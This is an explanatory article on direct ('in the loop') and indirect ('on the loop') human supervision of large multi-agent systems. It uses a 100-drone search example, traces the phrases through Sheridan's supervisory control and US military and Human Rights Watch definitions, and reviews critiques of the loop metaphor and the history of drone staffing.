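# Man in the Loop and Man on the Loop: Direct and Indirect Human Supervision of Large Multi-Agent Systems

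## Agents, control loops and supervision

"Man in the loop" and "man on the loop" name two roles a person can have in running a system of many machines or programs. A man in the loop commands, approves or corrects individual machines, and the system's work depends on those interventions. A man on the loop, in the sense Henry Hexmoor, Brian McLaughlan and Gaurav Tuli proposed in 2009, shapes the behaviour of the whole group and leaves individual actions to the machines. Military and policy writers use nearly the same phrase for a different role, that of someone who watches a machine and can veto its actions. Writers now usually say "human" instead of "man". Both roles draw on control engineering, the study of how devices regulate themselves, and on research into groups of autonomous machines.

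### The control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a device measures something, uses the measurement to select an action, carries it out, and measures again. The usual example is a household thermostat. In Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the air outside stays at 50°F (10°C) and the thermostat's setting (the setpoint) starts at 55°F (13°C). When the room falls a little below the setpoint, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace heats the house. When the room rises a little above the setpoint, the thermostat shuts the furnace off, the house cools, and the cycle begins again. At 6 a.m. the setpoint rises to 65°F (18°C), and the same cycle heats the house to the new temperature and keeps it there. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of another control textbook, treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the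 world through a device such as a furnace) as the central concept in control.

The occupant of the house sets the target temperature but does not operate the gas valve. The heating system "closes the loop", meaning that it measures its own results and corrects them. A furnace on a timer runs open-loop, because it burns for an hour whatever the temperature of the room.

A loop also regulates only what its sensor measures, which may differ from what the person cares about. One of the chapter's authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. Now he freezes in his study on cold days when dinner is in the oven, unless he resets the thermostat.

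### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* (artint.info) describes it as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting. A robot does this with physical sensors and motors, while a software agent works in a purely computational environment. The lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, by Russell, Norvig and Roli, express the same idea as a function, f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible histories of what the agent has sensed and A is the set of actions open to it. The function assigns an action to every history. The slides count even a thermostat as an agent. A reconnaissance drone has far more actions to choose from and far more to sense, including camera images, its position, its battery level and radio messages from its neighbours, but it repeats the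 same cycle of sensing, choosing and acting.

A multi-agent system consists of many agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Definitions differ on what counts as an agent. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) includes people as well as robots, satellites and language models. When discussing supervision, it is clearer to use "agent" only for machines and programs, and "supervisor" for the person responsible for the system while it runs.

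One supervisor might oversee 100 reconnaissance drones searching an area of ten kilometres by ten, an average of one square kilometre per drone. This scale is realistic. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on field exercises that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran at army urban training sites, where one "swarm commander" deployed 100 robots of different kinds. The commander completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says the group included both ground and aerial robots, and that Adams sees a business case for delivery drones on a similar scale.

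*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists parallelism, robustness, flexibility and decentralization as advantages of using many agents. In the drone case, one hundred drones can search many places at once, and if one crashes, the other 99 continue. The supervisor can add ten more halfway through the search, and no central computer has to coordinate every task.

The behaviour of a group can be hard to infer from the behaviour of its members. Suppose each drone moves away from its nearest neighbour until the gap is 200 metres. Drones that take off from the same truck will spread out into a loose net, although no drone has an instruction to form a net or a representation of one. The net is an example of community-level behaviour, a property of the group as a whole, like its coverage, spacing, caution or division of roles. Researchers call such behaviour emergent. *Multi-Agent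 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that a complex entity exhibits but that none of its interacting parts exhibits when viewed individually.

Emergent behaviour can just as easily be unwelcome. If the drones have a second rule, to hover whenever another drone is within 50 metres and wait for it to leave, two that meet in a narrow gap will hover there until their batteries run down. Engineers call this a deadlock. In a livelock, the agents keep moving but make no progress, as when both drones repeatedly dodge to the same side. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that deadlocks and livelocks can arise in a large system even if its designers have shown each agent to be safe on its own, and that dangerous behaviour of the whole system is hard to analyse after the fact. According to *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), coordination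 becomes harder as the number of agents grows, communication links fluctuate or the agents' objectives diverge. Knowing every rule in a drone's program is therefore not enough for a supervisor to know what 100 such drones will do together.

### Supervisory control

The best-known account of the supervisor's work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1992 he defined human supervisory control as one or more people intermittently programming a computer and continually receiving information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" through motors, valves or other effectors. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) and *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) both quote this definition. Sheridan had given a plainer description in a glossary in *Interaction of Human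 Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), where a person uses a computer's help to interpret what is happening and gives the computer subgoals, which it then tries to achieve automatically.

The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. In February 1983 the Committee on Human Factors of the US National Research Council held a workshop on the subject, chaired by Sheridan, and its report explains the analogy. A manager gives general directives, and the staff work out the detailed actions and send back summaries instead of everything they have seen. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved.

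The report also separates a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop and can respond to new information with only blanket authorization from the person. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a readable display, without any feedback of its own. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a draft by Cummings and Thornburg on power-grid control rooms, also places the automation between the people and the plant. It calls this arrangement "human on the loop", which is closer to the military phrase than to Hexmoor's.

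Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which Rakova and Chowdhury reproduce from his 2012 account. These functions apply to the drones as follows.

1. Planning: deciding beforehand what task to do and how to do it. The supervisor chooses the area, and settles how much risk the search is worth.
2. Teaching: programming the computer with the plan, here by loading boundaries, altitudes and search rules.
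3. Monitoring: watching the automatic operation to make sure that it goes as planned, and to detect failures.
4. Intervening: taking over after the machine has reached its goal, or interrupting it in an emergency to give it a new goal and a new program.
5. Learning: using the experience to do better next time, perhaps with a different altitude over woodland.

The division into five functions is a convention. Sheridan's 1984 text lists six because it counts discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function, and his short undated essay *Automation* also lists six, adding diagnosis. The committee's report uses "instructing" where the later list has "teaching", and notes that the functions run at different speeds. A supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments almost continuously, moves between intervening and instructing less often, and applies lessons to planning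 at long intervals.

That report's distinction between monitoring and intervening matters a good deal for groups of agents. The report treats adjusting a setpoint as part of monitoring, since automatic control continues meanwhile. It uses "intervening" only for interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another. For example, turning up a thermostat is part of monitoring, but shutting the gas valve by hand is an intervention.

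The scheme allows one person to supervise many machines. Sheridan placed one computer next to the supervisor, to communicate in terms that people understand, and several others at the task, each closing its own control loop. For the drones, these are the ground station and the 100 onboard computers. The committee described control as "fanning out" from the upper level to the lower, and accepted that the supervisor therefore cannot be aware of every event at once. Even a person with access to all the information might be unable to weigh it. The report therefore calls for a system that provides only the information a decision requires, in the most understandable form, and alerts the supervisor to conditions such as failures.

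Rahwan gives two reasons to involve a person even when machines close their own loops. A person can notice and correct misbehaviour, and can be held to account when the system does harm. Cummings and Thornburg add some evidence that people can also improve the result. In their experiment, five simulated unmanned vehicles searched an area and tracked the targets they found, using a planning algorithm that produced a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The algorithm ran either alone or with a person who could change its task assignments or ask for more frequent plans. With the person involved, the system found over 20 per cent more targets at all three intervals. It also searched more ground, except at the 120-second interval, where the difference was not statistically significant. These results may not hold for 100 vehicles, and Cummings and Thornburg cite earlier work in which operators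 who intervened too much made performance worse.

### One wish, two ways to carry it out

Suppose that the supervisor has lost three drones near a ridge in ten minutes, and now wants the whole group to search more cautiously.

She can intervene directly, by commanding, approving or correcting a particular agent or a single action. She goes through the map drone by drone. Drone 17 is about to cross the ridge, so she sends it round by the valley. Drone 18 is skimming a treeline, so she tells it to climb from 60 metres to 120. Drone 60 is over open pasture, so she confirms that it can carry on. Even at fifteen seconds an order, getting through all 100 drones takes 25 minutes, and drone 17 will have moved on well before she reaches drone 100.

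Indirect supervision means changing something that all or many agents respond to, and leaving each agent's actions to the agent. Let every drone rate the legs it could fly next by a simple score:

score = g − c × r

Here g is the new ground the leg would show, r is the risk of losing the drone on it, and c is a caution setting shared by all 100 drones. Each drone flies the leg with the highest score. For drone 17, the leg over the ridge has g = 10 and r = 4, while the leg along the valley has g = 7 and r = 1. With c at 0.5, the ridge scores 8 and the valley 6.5, so the drone crosses the ridge. If the supervisor raises c to 2, the ridge scores 2 and the valley 5, so the drone takes the valley. The choice changes at c = 1, where both legs score 6.

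Drone 60, over its pasture, can fly straight on (g = 10, r = 1) or turn (g = 7, r = 1). It flies straight on at any value of c. By changing c once, the supervisor has altered what one drone does but not what the other does, without naming either.

After the round of orders, she knows what she told drone 17 to do and why, because she made the judgement herself. Controlling single actions does not give her control of the group, since 100 sensible orders can still leave a strip of ground that no camera passes over. If she changes c instead, she knows its new value and the rule that uses it, and can work out that the drones will fly risky legs less often. She cannot predict which drones will turn away from which legs, because that depends on g and r, which each drone estimates on the spot. She controls how heavily every drone weighs risk, and the drones choose their own legs. If all the drones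 near the ridge now prefer the valley, the ridge goes unsearched, though she never ordered any drone to avoid it. She finds this out from a map of the group's coverage and can then lower c a little and check the map again, in effect running a slow control loop around the drones' 100 fast ones.

Her screen should differ as well. She needs drone 17's position, heading and surroundings to direct that drone. She needs coverage and losses for the whole group to set c, and other information may only get in the way. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes online trials in which people without special training steered large numbers of simple simulated robots by sending the same input to every robot. They performed better with a very simple display of the swarm's state. However, their task was to move a swarm, and movement is easier to see than caution.

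Some supervision falls between the two methods. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams says that commanders in the 100-robot exercises selected a "play", much as a quarterback does, and made minor adjustments to it rather than driving each vehicle.

Under Sheridan's definition, the supervisor of the drones has the same five functions (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning) whether she deals with drone 17 or with the setting it shares with 99 others. The definition therefore does not specify the level at which she should work, which leaves open what role the person should have in a large multi-agent system, and on what grounds.

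## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

A man in the loop has to intervene directly for the system to do its work. Hexmoor uses "on the loop" for a person who shapes the whole group by supervising it indirectly, while military and policy writers use it for a person who watches the machine and can stop it.

The supervisor of the 100 reconnaissance drones could hold any of these roles. If each drone hovers at the end of a leg until she approves the next one, she is in the loop. If she sets the shared caution value c and the drones pick their own legs, she is on the loop in the group-level sense. If she follows the drones on a map, ready to call one back, she is on the loop in the veto sense.

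### Where the phrases came from

"In the loop" comes from engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a drawing by Sheridan and his co-authors that may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. In the drawing, a machine's sensors feed a controller, which drives the actuators. The loop also extends to a person, who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

"On the loop" appeared in two different documents in the spring of 2009. In March, Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli published *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems* (2009). They wrote in the abstract that a supervisor of a large control system has to influence individuals, communities and the behaviour of the whole system. They had built "psycho-socio-cultural models" to mediate between these levels, and expected them to lower the supervisor's mental load enough for one person to guide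 a large system with competing objectives. They proposed the phrase "Man On The Loop" for this role of guiding the whole system, and contrasted it with handling the parts, which they called "typical micromanagement". They also tested the role's parameters in a simulation. The abstract doesn't mention approving or vetoing actions.

The phrase appeared on 18 May in the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). One of the plan's ten assumptions is that robust command and control allows "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of unmanned aircraft. In another passage, which Human Rights Watch later quoted, the Air Force expected people to be less and less "in the loop" and increasingly "on the loop", monitoring "the execution of certain decisions". Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reports that they would keep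 the authority and ability to override the system, which is the veto sense of the phrase.

US Air Force planners also had large groups in mind. They expected aircraft to swarm, which they described as one pilot directing many aircraft, and fewer operators to be "flying" sorties. They did not specify whether the pilot would direct the aircraft individually or through something the aircraft shared. The plan also discusses another loop, the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the planners expected automation to shorten. In arguments about weapons, "the loop" usually means the decision to attack within this cycle rather than the control loop that keeps an aircraft level.

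It is not clear who first used "on the loop". Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli presented it as their own proposal, but the Air Force put it in brackets in its plan without defining it, as though readers would recognise it. The plan's reference list contains only military documents. The two groups may have arrived at the phrase separately or picked it up from others who were already using it, and there may be older uses.

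The veto sense received a clear definition in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divides robotic weapons into three classes:

- human in the loop: the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command;
- human on the loop: the robot can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override it;
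- human out of the loop: the robot can do both without any human input or interaction.

None of these definitions depends on how many weapons the operator oversees. They describe the operator's formal power, but Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

### The wording and status of Directive 3000.09

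The US Department of Defense sets out US policy on such weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version has the same clause, with "shall" instead of "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the original.

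The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and the level can differ even between functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment over the use of force requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander could therefore satisfy the clause by making those decisions before launch and have no involvement afterwards.

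The directive's definitions do not use the word "loop", but the Congressional Research Service matches them to the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon, or "human in the loop" weapon, engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile can be semi-autonomous even though it steers itself after launch. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, or "human on the loop" weapon, selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene and end the engagement. An autonomous weapon without such supervision is "human out of the loop". The Department of Defense treats operator-supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous weapons, so under its definitions, an operator's ability to intervene does not make a weapon less autonomous.

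The word "group" in these definitions refers to the targets. An operator may select a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class, such as every aircraft of a certain model, is too broad to count as a specific target group. The directive does not distinguish an operator with one weapon from an operator with 100. Some of its other provisions come closer to group-level supervision. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request more input. Testing must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive would not cover the 100 reconnaissance drones, because it does not apply to unarmed platforms.

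The directive was not revised in 2025. On 26 March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still dated the latest update to January 2023, and described a law that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. There is no sign of a revision since then. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update to the definitions.

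The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, a separate document, in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates the action. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if monitoring counts as being in the loop, or if the actions that the software initiates are not critical.

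American allies word the requirement differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies whether a person must approve each action or only be able to stop it.

### Two separate questions

"On the loop" has two senses. One concerns authority, meaning whether a person must approve what happens, may veto it, or has no say. The other concerns the level at which the person acts, either on single agents or on the group.

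Sheridan and William Verplank had already published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale runs from the person making the decisions to the computer making them. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to stop the action before carrying it out. The line between a man in the loop and a human on the loop in the veto sense falls between these two levels. Wilson and colleagues observe that such levels usually differ in sequence and initiative, for example in whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. The number of machines under one person is a separate variable, so a supervisor could work at either level with one drone or with 100.

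Combining the two questions gives six cases. Two of the examples in the table come from air defence. Iron Dome is an Israeli system that shoots down rockets, and C-RAM is an American gun that fires at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

| | Single agents or actions | The whole group |
|---|---|---|
| **A person must order or approve it** | An Iron Dome operator gives the command to fire at a rocket | The drones' shared caution setting changes only when the supervisor changes it |
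| **It happens unless a person stops it** | A C-RAM operator can override a shot | All 100 drones move to the next search area at noon unless the supervisor cancels the move |
| **Nobody has a say while the system runs** | A drone out of radio contact picks its next leg | Drones with their radios off spread into a net under rules fixed before launch |

The table sorts decisions rather than people, since one person can be in several cells. The supervisor who sets c is in the top right cell for that setting, because only she changes it. For the individual legs, she may be in the bottom left cell, with no say in them. If she also has a button that recalls any drone, she is in the middle left cell for the legs. A supervisor who is on the loop in the group-level sense may therefore be unable to stop drone 17.

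Military speakers sometimes use one phrase to answer both questions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Colonel Brandon Baker, who was in charge of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop". He meant that a pilot would be in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft instead of controlling a single one, which is a move from the left column to the right. Baker also said that a human would still make the decisions about airstrikes, so strikes stay in the top row. A listener who knew only the veto sense of "on the loop" could easily conclude that the fleet would attack unless the pilot stopped it.

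### Hard cases

An air-defence operator who can veto single shots is on the loop only in the veto sense. He intervenes directly when he cancels a shot, but he is not in the loop because the gun can fire without him. He is not on the loop in Hexmoor's sense either, because he deals with one shot at a time.

In practice it can be hard to tell which role such an operator has. Human Rights Watch cites a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies the C-RAM's target. It also quotes the writer Peter Singer, who says the person's part is mainly in the initial programming. Once the gun is running, he says, the operator "really only exercises veto power" and has half a second to use it. The operator is in the loop in the Army's account and on the loop in Singer's. If the gun fires when the operator does nothing, he has only a veto and is on the loop. If it needs his approval to fire, he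 is in the loop.

That test leaves out time. The Iron Dome operator must give a command before the system fires, but he has to decide almost at once, so he may have no more time to think than the C-RAM operator. Under the US directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, the operator must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, so a veto that comes too late does not count. An operator who monitors a system may also have no veto at all. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator of the German Mantis system, who "only has to monitor" it, could also override it.

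A controller who sets a no-fly zone for all the drones is on the loop in the group-level sense, because she changes a rule that every drone obeys and each drone plans its own route around the zone. A no-fly zone over the ridge is stricter than the caution setting because it stops a drone from crossing at any value of g. With c at 2 and no such zone, the valley leg (g = 7, r = 1) scores 5 and a ridge leg with r = 4 scores g − 8, so a drone will still cross the ridge if the leg would show more than 13 units of new ground.

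The zone may affect only the few drones near the ridge, but drawing it is still indirect supervision, because the same rule would turn back any other drone that came that way. If the controller instead drew a small zone across drone 17's path just to make that drone turn, and deleted it a minute later, she would effectively be intervening directly, because she would be using a shared rule to give an order to a single drone.

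A commander who gives orders to one squad of ten drones fits neither column of the table exactly. She names the drones, as she would in direct intervention, but if she tells them to search the eastern slope and they divide it among themselves, each drone determines its own actions and she is supervising the squad indirectly. If she gives each drone a position and a heading, she is commanding ten agents directly, even if she calls them a squad. Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli allowed for such a middle level when they listed communities between individuals and the system as a whole.

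The difference also affects her workload. If each order takes fifteen seconds, she needs 25 minutes to direct 100 drones one by one, two and a half minutes to direct ten squads, and fifteen seconds to change one shared setting. Since she can also direct groups of intermediate size, it is useful to state how many agents each instruction covers.

A designer who fixes the rules before launch can shape the group more than anyone else does, but he is not on the loop in either sense. A supervisor in Sheridan's sense stays in touch with the system while it runs, whereas the designer does some planning and teaching beforehand and then leaves the system to run. If nobody else is watching, the group has no human on the loop. If the designer studies each flight and adjusts the rules before the next one, he closes a slow loop across flights, but he still cannot influence a flight in progress.

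A supervisor can unintentionally end up in the designer's position. If jamming cuts her off from the drones, they continue with the last value of c she sent, and she can neither change it nor see its effects. The Congressional Research Service notes that people expect fully autonomous weapons to be useful where communications are poor or absent. How much the loss of contact matters under US policy depends on how much judgment the commander exercised beforehand, because the directive accepts judgment about when, where and why to use a weapon. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 classification, a weapon that selects and attacks targets after losing contact is out of the loop, however carefully the commander planned its use.

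### Criticism of the loop metaphor

Some critics would rather drop the phrase. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that policymakers adopted an engineering term and used it to move people further away from the systems they are supposed to control. Writers also don't use the terms consistently. Leins and Kaspersen say the original human "in the loop" could halt the system, while Human Rights Watch assigns that power to the human on the loop.

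Their example is Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 had the job of warning the Soviet leadership of a nuclear attack. When the warning system reported incoming missiles, he judged it to be a malfunction. Leins and Kaspersen say that he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas today's automated systems decide in milliseconds. Their seven objections are as follows:

1. The loop is the whole system of sensors, data, software and actuators, and no single person can understand and oversee all of it.
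2. Few people are able to examine code while it is running.
3. People who watch a largely autonomous system get bored and distracted.
4. Many systems are too fast or too complex for anyone to challenge them in time.
5. Distance adds network delays and deprives the person of information.
6. The "human" usually comes from a narrow group that may not represent the people affected.
7. As automation spreads, people lose the skills they would need to question it.

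The objections about boredom and speed apply most strongly to the veto sense, because a veto works only if the person notices a bad action and reaches the button in time. They apply less to the group-level sense, because a supervisor who adjusts c does not have to catch drone 17 at the ridge and can spend several minutes studying a map of losses. The objection about understanding is harder for her to answer, since she has to foresee how a new setting will affect 100 drones at once. Leins and Kaspersen would prefer to ask whether automation is the right choice at all, and to involve experts from several disciplines throughout a system's life.

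Wilson and colleagues object to the metaphor because everyday speech confuses two kinds of loop. When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information, but normally nobody expects you to act on it. In a control loop, instructions also flow back to the machine. Describing a person as "in the loop" therefore suggests control, even though they may only be receiving information.

The paper is mainly about systems that make or recommend decisions about people, for instance in healthcare triage. Wilson and colleagues argue that such systems usually have no loop, because data come from many places and the decision does not routinely flow back to them. They call using the phrase to make these systems look safe "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also see a legal incentive for it. Certain rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated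 processing, so a nominal human reviewer can take a system outside those rules.

They support their doubts with a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The survey is a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps, but it does not show that people are useless as supervisors of vehicles. In the experiment by Cummings and Thornburg, the planning algorithm found more targets with a person's help than without it.

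The best case for keeping the word comes from the same paper. Wilson and colleagues accept that robots have real control loops and that remote human supervision has always been a feature of robotic system design, and they present Sheridan's drawing as a true "human in the loop" system. Drones and satellites work this way. The supervisor receives information from them, sends back instructions or settings, and sees the effect in the next reports. A software agent that adjusts a building's cooling and measures the result is also in a control loop, but one that sorts job applications and receives no data on what happened to them is not.

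The phrases also make a useful distinction between machines that wait when the person does nothing and machines that carry on. Vaguer wording about oversight and judgment leaves that open. But a label such as "human on the loop" is too short to describe a person's role by itself. A fuller description, such as "The supervisor sets one caution value for all 100 drones, sees their losses every minute and cannot recall individual drones", states the person's authority, the level at which she acts and the information she has.

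## Why direct intervention became the default

Most remotely operated machines have had at least one operator each, and often several. Egerstedt (2014), in *Human Interactions With Complex Networks*, calls this the "many-to-one relationship". Some of the reasons were technical, in that nobody could make the machines work any other way. Others were institutional or legal, and these can outlast the technical ones, since a better autopilot does not by itself change a staffing rule or an airspace regulation.

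### Piloting from a distance

The MQ-1 Predator, a surveillance aircraft that the US Air Force later armed, drew its crews from manned aviation. According to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2002), a page on a military news site, the Predator was unstable in flight and hard to take off and land, and its control station gave the pilot poor feedback. Somebody had to handle each aircraft from moment to moment, because a setting shared across several aircraft could not have landed any of them.

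The US Air Force set stricter staffing rules than its drones required. StrategyPage (2005) reported that it insisted on officers who were also pilots of manned aircraft, while the other services let non-commissioned officers who were not pilots fly their drones. In its 2009 flight plan, the Air Force explained that experienced pilots needed only about three months' training before they could fly in combat almost unsupervised, which suited an aircraft that had gone quickly from demonstration into service. By 2009 the Air Force needed too many pilots for this to continue and was testing a separate training route.

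By then a Predator could also fly a pre-programmed route, but a qualified pilot was still in charge of it. The Air Force likewise treated the operator of a small, hand-launched Raven as the equivalent of the pilot in command of a manned aircraft, whether the operator was steering the drone or it was navigating by GPS. Direct control had started as a technical need and become an institutional habit. Most of that need is gone for 100 cheap drones that keep themselves level and avoid one another.

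### Few machines, many people

Early spacecraft had even larger crews on the ground. In November 1970 the Soviet Union landed the rover Lunokhod 1 on the Moon, and a team of five drove it from Earth: a commander, a driver, a navigator, an engineer and an antenna operator. Radio signals took about two and a half seconds to go there and back, so the driver saw the effect of each command late. In the Apollo programme's control room in Houston, each controller watched one part of a single mission, such as guidance or electrical power, and answered to a flight director. Losing the vehicle would have ended the mission, so a large staff was a sensible precaution.

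The Predator was cheaper, but it still needed a lot of people. StrategyPage counted 63 for a system of four aircraft in 2002, or nearly 16 per aircraft. The crew for a single flight was much smaller. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) lists a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who supplies the other two with information. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, part of a study for NATO, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) also use the example of three operators for one vehicle, and ask what it would take to have one operator for three vehicles.

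Most of the staff needed for drone operations maintained the aircraft or analysed what they collected. In 2009 the Air Force wanted to keep up 50 continuous patrols by Predators and Reapers (the Predator's larger successor), a few by the high-altitude Global Hawk, and some groups of small drones. Its planners estimated that this would take about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators, 900 intelligence coordinators, 680 operators of small drones, 5,500 maintainers and 5,300 people to process and analyse the results. These figures add up to 15,470, although the plan's stated total is "nearly 15,000". Maintainers and analysts make up 70 per cent of the staff. A new way of supervising aircraft in flight would not reduce the repair work or the amount of video to watch.

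Large crews were needed for partly technical and partly economic reasons, which weaken as machines become cheaper. By 2009, the Air Force had bought 442 hand-launched Wasp III drones. It required that a single person be able to carry, launch, operate and recover a drone of this kind. That reduced the crew to one person per drone, but several drones guarding an air base still needed several operators, who had to keep coordinating to avoid gaps and collisions. The planners expected that one pilot directing all the drones would do the job more efficiently.

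### One pilot, four Predators

The Air Force did try to reverse the ratio. In September 2005, testers in Nevada had one pilot control two Predators at once, and then four (US Air Force, *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*). The system, called multi-aircraft control, became operational the following March and flew its first sortie in the Iraq war (Dumboski, 2006, *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*). A pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three flew near stationary targets. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five pilots and sensor operators in total instead of eight.

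This was still direct intervention, because the pilot gave orders to individual aircraft and relied on automation for those that needed little attention. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*, Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman suggests a sensor operator could handle simple tasks such as monitoring a site, with the pilot taking over for an airstrike. At the time, the Air Force had only one such console at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

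Colonel Eric Mathewson, who led the Air Force's task force on unmanned aircraft, estimated the potential savings for 50 Reaper patrols. Mathewson (2009), in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a briefing on the plan, gives these figures:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per aircraft | 10 for each of 50 patrols, plus 70 for aircraft in transit | 570 |
| Multi-aircraft control | 5 for each of 50 patrols, who also handle transit | 250 |
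| Multi-aircraft control, with half the patrols automated | 5 for each of 25 patrols, plus 25 to monitor the automated ones | 150 |

A continuous patrol needs ten pilots because they work in shifts. The briefing gives the savings as 56 per cent and 64 per cent. The first figure is correct, but the second should be 74 per cent, because the number of pilots falls from 570 to 150. All of these figures were projections, and Mathewson put no date on the last row. Even the full saving of 420 pilots is less than 3 per cent of the workforce in the flight plan.

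Mathewson expected the 250-pilot arrangement in 2012. Some years later, Lieutenant General Robert Otto said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Do You Spell Relief* that the Air Force was losing a net four pilots a month, and with them one patrol every two months. That is eight pilots per patrol, closer to the old ten than the planned five. Otto wanted to cut the number of patrols from 65 to 60 to relieve crews working six-day weeks. The supply of pilots still limited how many aircraft the Air Force could use.

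### Automation that fails in unfamiliar situations

Designers usually fix the rules of an automated system early on, so it may not be able to handle circumstances they did not foresee. Draper and colleagues call this brittleness. They recommend high levels of automation for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure, but advise against them for command and control, where situations change and decisions carry more risk. In 1983, for example, an automated system raised a false missile alarm, and a person, Stanislav Petrov, caught the error.

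This reason was technical. Better software has weakened it, as the exercises with 100 robots under one commander suggest, but has not removed it. When machines are cheap, the supervisor can afford to lose one drone to an unexpected situation. However, if all 100 drones run the same program, they share its mistakes, and one such situation could bring down dozens. An operator for every drone might prevent some of those losses, but would cost more than many of the drones are worth.

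An operator can also rescue a machine only while the radio link works. Draper and colleagues point out that a remote operator may have delayed signals, too little bandwidth to see the whole scene, or no link at all. Even a directly controlled drone therefore needs to be able to make some corrections on its own.

### Rules and training for each aircraft

Aviation authorities treated each drone as an aircraft with a pilot. According to Mathewson's briefing, US, international and military authorities applied the same regulatory and safety requirements to unmanned aircraft as to manned ones. In 2014 the Air Force complained that its drones were largely confined to special military airspace. To fly elsewhere in the United States, they needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration or precautions such as a chase aircraft to accompany the drone.

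This reason was legal, and low prices do not remove it. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 general rules for small commercial drones barred one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. This does not restrict someone with a single drone, but a person supervising 100 needs either a waiver or 99 other pilots. Regulators can grant waivers or change the rule, but they need evidence that one person can safely be responsible for the whole group.

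Training was also specific to each vehicle. Manned aircraft have a standard arrangement of the main instruments, which helps pilots move from one type to another. Draper and colleagues found no such standard for unmanned vehicles. Each manufacturer designed its own control station, so operators had to learn each one almost from scratch. Air University's *Air Force to Retire MQ-1 Predator Drone, Transition to MQ-9 Reaper* quotes an official who could not move people between squadrons without "paying the penalty" of retraining them. The Air Force expected to avoid this retraining by keeping only the Reaper.

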